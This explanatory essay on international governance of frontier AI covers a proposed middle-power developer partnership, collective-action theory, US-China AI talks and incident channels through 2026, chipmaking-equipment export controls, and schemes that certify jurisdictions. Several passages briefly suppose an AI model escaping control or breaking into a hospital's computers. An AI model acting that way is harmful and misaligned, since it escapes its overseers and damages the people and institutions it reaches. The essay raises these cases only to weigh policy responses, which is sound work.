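Some governments may try to create a frontier developer. In a proposal from Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, Abecassis and colleagues argue that if countries other than the United States and China rely on foreign models, the supplier's government can cut them off, as the US government did to Anthropic's foreign customers in June 2026. If they use less AI, they may fall behind economically and militarily. National developers would duplicate each other's costs and still trail the leaders, so the authors propose that a group of middle powers pool their computers, researchers and data in one partnership with a few central sites.

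Their combined computing power was modest when the proposal appeared. In October 2025, the known AI clusters in the G7 countries other than the United States had about 79,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1,079,000 in the United States and 231,000 in China. If those 79,000 could have worked as one cluster, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would have taken 59 days. Germany's Jupiter supercomputer, with 24,000 GPUs, would need more than six months for the same run, assuming each GPU matches an H100.

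The European Union's plans are larger and include five "gigafactories" with more than 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. If each chip matches 2.5 H100s, as Nvidia's B300 does, one gigafactory would have about as much capacity as OpenAI needed for GPT-6 Astra, and all five would have about 85 percent as much as Colossus 2 has today. By 2028, however, the planned Microsoft site in Wisconsin could be more than three times as large as the five combined. Abecassis and colleagues accept that the partnership couldn't match American spending and would have to bet on new methods. They also assume it could keep buying American chips, but depending on those chips would let the US government delay it.

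National projects in Asia are further from the frontier. In April 2025, India's government chose Sarvam AI to build a national language model and promised it about 4,000 H100s for six months. Running at a quarter of their peak speed, these chips could complete about 16 percent of a 10^26 FLOP training run in that time. South Korea selected five teams that August to compete to build a national model, and Japan has paid for some of its developers' compute since 2024 through its GENIAC program. The data centers planned in India and South Korea would be large enough for frontier training, but a foreign developer might end up renting them.

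The partnership would be a new decision-maker, and Abecassis and colleagues think it would be a careful one. It wouldn't owe shareholders a quick profit, and it could specialize in reliable models for customers that need to trust them, such as governments. Abecassis and colleagues also hope it would attract researchers who dislike the present developers' secrecy, which would push those developers to behave better to keep their staff. Having their own frontier model would give the partnership's members more influence over international rules. And since safety research is partly a best-shot good, adding a developer would raise the chance of a discovery that everyone can use.

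The case against the partnership is that even a careful developer adds risk. Suppose five developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster in a given year, for a combined chance of 4.9 percent. Adding a sixth that is twice as careful, at 0.5 percent, raises the combined chance to 5.4 percent. To cancel that out, the sixth developer's example or discoveries would have to reduce each of the others' risks by about a tenth. That could happen, but nobody has shown that it would. The partnership might also hire safety researchers away from the leading companies, or cut corners itself, since it would start behind and its founders want it to move fast.

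The partnership compares better if the alternative is several national developers. If five middle powers would otherwise each build their own, the world would have ten developers, and at a 1 percent risk each, the total risk would be 9.6 percent. With a single shared developer instead, there would be six, and the total would be 5.9 percent. However, Abecassis and colleagues doubt that middle powers could reach the frontier separately. The fewer that could, the fewer dangerous developers the partnership would replace.

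A partnership of several governments could also have safeguards that a company lacks. If each member could halt a training run, the most cautious one would set the standard, the reverse of a weakest-link problem. But these vetoes would conflict with the quick decisions the proposal calls for, and a member could use its veto for unrelated political ends. How the members provide access to the finished model matters as much. Abecassis and colleagues leave the founding members to choose whether to license it, run it centrally or publish the weights. Running it centrally would keep the safeguards under one organization's control, while publishing the weights would let anyone remove them.

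## Cooperation among a few states: the arguments and the record

All of today's frontier developers are American or Chinese, so an agreement between their two governments could cover nearly all frontier training. Political scientists disagree about whether having so few parties makes agreement easier.

### Why a small group should find it easier

In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson explained why small groups often pay for shared goods that large groups go without. Each member of a small group gets a bigger share of the benefit, and one member's share may be worth more than the whole cost. Suppose a laboratory that investigates AI accidents costs $30 million a year, and its findings are worth $100 million a year to the states that use them. If two states benefit equally, each gets $50 million, so either would pay for the laboratory alone. If five states benefit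 equally, each gets $20 million, so none would pay for it alone. They would have to agree on how to split the bill, and organizing that takes time and money.

Olson's argument is about free-riding, so it applies better to shared facilities and safety research than to a government's control over its own developers. Under the minimum rule, no government can rely on another to control its developers for it.

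The political scientist Kenneth Oye added more general reasons in his 1985 article *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy*. (Anarchy here means only that no world government can enforce agreements.) Bargaining gets harder as the number of states grows, because there are more interests to reconcile. Two states have one relationship to manage, five have 10 and twenty have 190. Cheating also becomes harder to notice and even harder to punish. If one of two states breaks a deal, the other can stop complying, which hurts only the cheat. In a deal among twenty, a state that stops complying also hurts the 18 that kept their word, and each compliant state would rather leave the punishing to another.

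Retaliation in kind makes little sense in AI safety, however. If Chinese developers broke an agreement on careful training, American developers could drop their own precautions, but that would put Americans in more danger too. With only two parties, it is easy to see whom to punish, but the punishment would have to be something other than laxer training, such as withholding chips or closing a market.

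### Why two rivals may refuse a good deal

These arguments assume that each state cares only about its own gains. Other scholars, notably Joseph Grieco, objected that a state may reject a beneficial deal if its rival would gain more. In *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), Duncan Snidal found that this concern hinders cooperation most between two states and fades quickly as more states of similar size join.

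Suppose two states consider a deal under which neither trains a model above a certain size until it passes safety tests. The table gives invented yearly gains in billions of dollars. The last column is for a state that subtracts 40 percent of its rival's gain from its own.

| What happens | Own gain | Rival's gain | Value to a rivalrous state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 10 | 10 | 6.0 |
| It refuses, the rival accepts | 9 | 2 | 8.2 |
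| It accepts, the rival refuses | 2 | 9 | −1.6 |
| Both refuse | 6 | 6 | 3.6 |

A non-rivalrous state would accept if it expected the other to, because it would gain 10 by accepting and only 9 by refusing. The lead from refusing isn't worth the extra risk of an accident. A rivalrous state subtracts part of the other's gain from its own, so it does better by refusing whatever the other does. It gets 8.2 rather than 6 if the other accepts, and 3.6 rather than −1.6 if the other refuses. Both therefore refuse and gain 6 each before the subtraction, when they could have gained 10. With these gains, the deal fails whenever the states subtract more than an eighth of each other's gain.

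If there are five equally powerful states and two of them consider the same deal, each still subtracts 40 percent of the other states' average gain. That average now covers four states, so the partner's gain counts for only 10 percent. If its partner accepts, a state now gets 9.0 from accepting and 8.8 from refusing, so the deal can hold. The deal still fails with three states, and narrowly fails with four.

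Adding states helps only if they matter as rivals. If nine-tenths of the US government's rivalry were with China, it would still subtract 36 percent of China's gain from its own however many other countries signed, and the deal would fail. Frontier AI looks more like this case than like one with five equal powers, since no third country has developers close to the American and Chinese ones. Adding a country such as Norway would slow the talks without reducing the US government's fear of China.

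Together, the two sides of this debate imply that the United States and China can quickly reach an agreement that gives neither an advantage, but will struggle to agree on anything that limits training. The pairs who did so well in the laboratory experiments were not rivals in this way.

### The American and Chinese talks

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls the results modest. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the delegations were badly matched, because the Americans sent technical experts and the Chinese sent political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* explains that Washington treated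 the talks as a way to manage AI's risks, while Beijing saw them more as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

That November in Lima, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel ended when the US administration changed, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*. When only two states cooperate, a change of government in either is enough to end the cooperation. More than two years passed without another official dialogue, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, calls remarkable given the pace of AI development.

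In Beijing in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to try again. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's announcement that the two governments would hold a dialogue, but gives no date or agenda. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, the sociologist Junmin Wang judged the summit "almost unfruitful" on science and technology. A Chinese specialist quoted by the newsletter AI Safety in China considered a sweeping agreement unrealistic. She recommended narrow topics, such as technical exchanges on evaluating models and a way to communicate about accidents, and warned that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack.

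On September 20, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in New York, but kept chip export controls out of the proposal, Stanciuc reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026). The same round of trade talks included what China's Commerce Ministry called the first dialogue on AI under the trade-talks mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Less than a week later, at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a communication channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts side by side. They are almost identical, though the US promised the next exchange "by" November and China promised it "in" November.

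Neither text defined an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel, or what each side would tell the other. According to 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from an account linked to Chinese state television, someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been short and that the two countries planned to take up specifics in November. The commentary listed the questions still to settle: what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, how soon a government must report an incident, what information it must share, and what happens if it doesn't.

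Bessent raised expectations again on November 10, when he said the two sides expected to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI (Reuters report, carried by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The official Chinese account was more general. Xi said the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control (Xinhua, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026). Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed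 to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

It isn't clear from public reports whether the separate November session took place. On November 24, *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described it as scheduled for that month.

| Subject | United States | China | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Humans control their use (2024) | The same | A way to check |
| Other military uses | Humans take part in major decisions, according to Bessent | AI stays under human control, according to Xi | A definition of "major," and a way to check |
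| Incidents | A communication channel | The same | Which incidents, how fast, with what details |
| Tests before release | Expects to exchange methods | Has shown interest in shared risk categories | Any test that a developer must pass |
| Size or speed of training | No commitment | No commitment | Any limit |
| Inspection of developers or data centers | No commitment | No commitment | Any right of access |
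| Protection of model weights | No commitment | No commitment | Any standard |

The speed of the September agreement supports Oye's view that two states can bargain easily, although officials had had since May to prepare. The agreement's content supports Snidal's view, because everything the two governments have accepted so far requires little of them and gives neither an advantage over the other. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to chips, and Bessent told CNBC that keeping a technological lead was the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models.

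Rivalry may not be the whole explanation. Perhaps neither government believes that the danger justifies a limit on training. Each also lacks a reliable way to tell whether the other is keeping one. A few meetings are too little evidence to separate these causes, but they do show that having only two parties was not enough to produce a limit.

The incident channel could still be valuable. Suppose each country has a 2 percent yearly chance of an AI accident that harms the other, and one in ten such accidents would lead to a military confrontation. The chance of a confrontation is then about 0.4 percent a year. A channel that prevents half of these confrontations lowers it to 0.2 percent, but the chance of an accident stays at about 4 percent. Abiri likewise argues that reporting works only after something has gone wrong, so the next subject should be what developers have to do before they release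 a powerful system. Requirements that apply only at release would still come too late for accidents during testing, like the one at Hugging Face.

### The controls on chip-making machines

A small group of states has cooperated much more closely on the machines that make advanced chips. In October 2022 the United States restricted its own companies' sales of these machines to China. American manufacturers such as Applied Materials and Lam Research complained that they would lose business to foreign competitors. The restrictions would also achieve little if Tokyo Electron in Japan or ASML in the Netherlands filled the orders. This was a weakest-link problem, because one willing seller could undo much of the effect of the others' restraint.

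After months of pressure, the United States reached an understanding with the Dutch and Japanese governments in January 2023 on exports of chipmaking equipment. The three governments never published a joint text, and each changed its own export rules. Japan began requiring export licenses for 23 types of equipment in July 2023, and the Netherlands began requiring them for ASML's more advanced deep-ultraviolet machines that September. The Dutch government had kept ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China since 2019. Neither country's new rules named China as the target.

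The arrangement held through its first two years and became stricter. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over the licensing of two older ASML models that Washington had been restricting under American law. That December the United States extended its rules to more foreign-made equipment but exempted exports from Japan and the Netherlands, which had comparable controls. But Chinese factories bought heavily before the Dutch and Japanese rules took effect and kept buying older machines afterward. Sales to China made up 49 percent of ASML's revenue from new machines in the first quarter of 2024. The three governments also disagreed about whether ASML and Tokyo Electron should keep servicing equipment they had already sold.

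The small number of governments clearly helped. Such controls usually go through the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that decides by consensus. Russia is a member, so it could have blocked these controls there. Three governments could agree in private, and they had only a handful of companies to supervise. Secret sales are also difficult because a lithography machine is about the size of a bus and costs tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

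A deal between the United States and China would lack most of these advantages. The Dutch and Japanese gave up sales to a third country, but they didn't have to limit their own military or scientific progress, or let American inspectors look at secrets. They were also allies who relied on the United States for defense. Washington alone could threaten to restrict ASML's machines, because they contain American parts, but it has no comparable leverage over Beijing. The United States and China would each have to restrain itself for the benefit of a rival. The Dutch and Japanese case is good evidence for Olson's and Oye's arguments, but it hardly tests Snidal's, because the three suppliers weren't each other's main rivals.

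The controls also made a later deal with China harder in one respect. They have given Beijing a strong reason to build an industry that doesn't need foreign chips, which are the most obvious thing Washington could offer in exchange for limits or inspections.

### Rules for a few companies

Belfield's proposals begin with the five to ten companies that can afford frontier training. Their governments would require risk assessments and approval before the largest runs, and data centers would report how customers use their compute. An international agency, modeled on the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would check whether each country's rules were good enough. Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export advanced chips to any country whose rules fell short.

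This design needs the United States and China as members because the developers are there, and Britain would be useful because of its authority over Google DeepMind. It also needs the states that supply chips, chiefly the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan, because the threat to withhold chips depends on them. Hosts such as Malaysia and the UAE don't have to be founders, since they would need certification to keep buying chips.

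If the United States refused, the design would probably fail, because it would lose authority over five of the largest developers and most of the companies that design AI chips. Taiwan could in theory stop supplying American data centers, but it has strong reason not to because it relies on American weapons.

If China refused, the agency could still start work, but the penalty for refusing would be weak. Bessent said in November that the best chip China could buy under license was Nvidia's H200, a second-tier product, and that Chinese companies had ordered few of them, according to AsiaOne. Losing access to the H200 as well would hurt China, but less than a chip cutoff would have before 2022.

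Partial membership would still reduce the risk somewhat. Suppose five American and eight Chinese developers each have a 1 percent yearly chance of causing a disaster, for a combined chance of 12.2 percent. If the rules halved each developer's risk, covering only the Americans would lower the total to 10.0 percent, and covering all thirteen would lower it to 6.3 percent. The real benefit of an American-only system might be larger, because American developers have far more compute and may train more dangerous models. It might be smaller if the rules slowed American developers down and Chinese developers took more risks to overtake them.

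### Certifying jurisdictions

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and eleven co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would set minimum standards and certify whole jurisdictions instead of inspecting each company. A jurisdiction would qualify by adopting adequate rules and enforcing them on every developer in its territory. Members would ban imports of goods that contain AI from uncertified jurisdictions or were made with it. They could also refuse to sell AI chips to such jurisdictions.

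Aviation works similarly. A United Nations agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines, and American regulators can restrict flights by airlines from a country that falls short. That gives the country's government a reason to improve its supervision, and foreign inspectors don't have to check every aircraft.

Large markets are the most important members in this system, because the penalty is the loss of customers. The European Union, Japan and India could therefore have more influence here than in Belfield's system, even though none of them has a frontier developer. The threat should be effective against a small exporter. A host like Malaysia, which sells most of what it makes abroad, would be badly hurt by losing its certificate.

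A trade ban would be much less effective against either of the two largest states. If China stayed out, members would have to ban any Chinese product designed or made with uncertified AI. That could soon cover most of China's manufactured exports, and importers would have trouble telling which products qualified. Governments would be under heavy pressure to make exceptions. If the United States stayed out, members would have to give up American models and cloud services that their companies use every day. The ban might hurt members more than it hurt the United States, at least until they had alternatives.

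The proposal also covers only civilian AI, which makes it easier for governments to accept, but a state could keep its certificate while moving its riskiest training into a military program. Each certificate also depends on how well the national regulator supervises developers, so a country with eight developers could pass its audit while one of them ignored the rules. The system would reduce the number of governments to watch, but not the number of developers that could break the rules.

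### The states left out

Most countries would have no say in a deal between Washington and Beijing, although an escaped model could reach their computers too. Some of them have considerable bargaining power. South Korea makes memory chips that both sides need, Malaysia has one of the largest known sites, and the European Union has a market that American developers don't want to lose. Others, such as Ghana and Bangladesh, have none of these.

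The main argument for starting with two states is speed. The United States and China have the frontier developers, and every extra party would bring its own demands. The 1963 nuclear test ban is a precedent. That July, American, Soviet and British negotiators agreed in less than two weeks to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water, after years of failure in larger forums. More than 100 other states then signed. France and China refused, and France kept testing in the atmosphere until 1974 and China until 1980, but atmospheric testing by the first three powers, the largest source of fallout, had stopped.

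Meetings of many countries on AI have produced less so far. In November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration along with the European Union. It recognized the risk of serious harm from frontier models but did not commit the signatories to any particular safeguard. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign even a general statement. Trump said at the Shenzhen summit that he opposed global regulation that could control AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). While he is president, the United States might not sign a proposal that requires a worldwide body.

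The argument for wide membership from the start is that two states will choose too little safety for everyone else. Suppose a strict agreement would reduce the yearly chance of a disaster by one percentage point, and a disaster would cost the United States and China $1 trillion each and other countries $8 trillion. The agreement would then be worth $10 billion a year to each of the two and $80 billion a year to the rest. If it costs each of the two $12 billion a year in slower progress, they will reject it, although the world would be $76 billion a year better off with it. The other countries could persuade them to accept with concessions worth a little over $4 billion a year in total, but only if they are in the negotiations.

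France or India could also see a two-state ban on new frontier developers as a cartel. They would then have less reason to keep dangerous chips or models away from others, and their help will matter more as training gets cheaper. A limit that covers 13 developers this year could miss a new one in a country that has not signed the agreement.

Taiwan is an unusually difficult case because both proposals need its help to control chips, but Beijing regards it as part of China and would not accept it as an equal member. Washington would probably have to get Taiwan's cooperation separately, which would give Taiwan's government less say over rules that depend on its factories.

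The arguments for speed seem stronger for limits on training than for the incident channel, since no agreement on limits would be worth much without both Washington and Beijing. If a Chinese model broke into a Brazilian hospital's computers, the September agreement would give Brazil no right to hear about it, even if Beijing had told Washington within the hour. Passing such warnings on to the countries affected would be a very small burden on the two governments and wouldn't give either an advantage over the other. The Chinese commentary on the November agenda also called for more countries to be heard.
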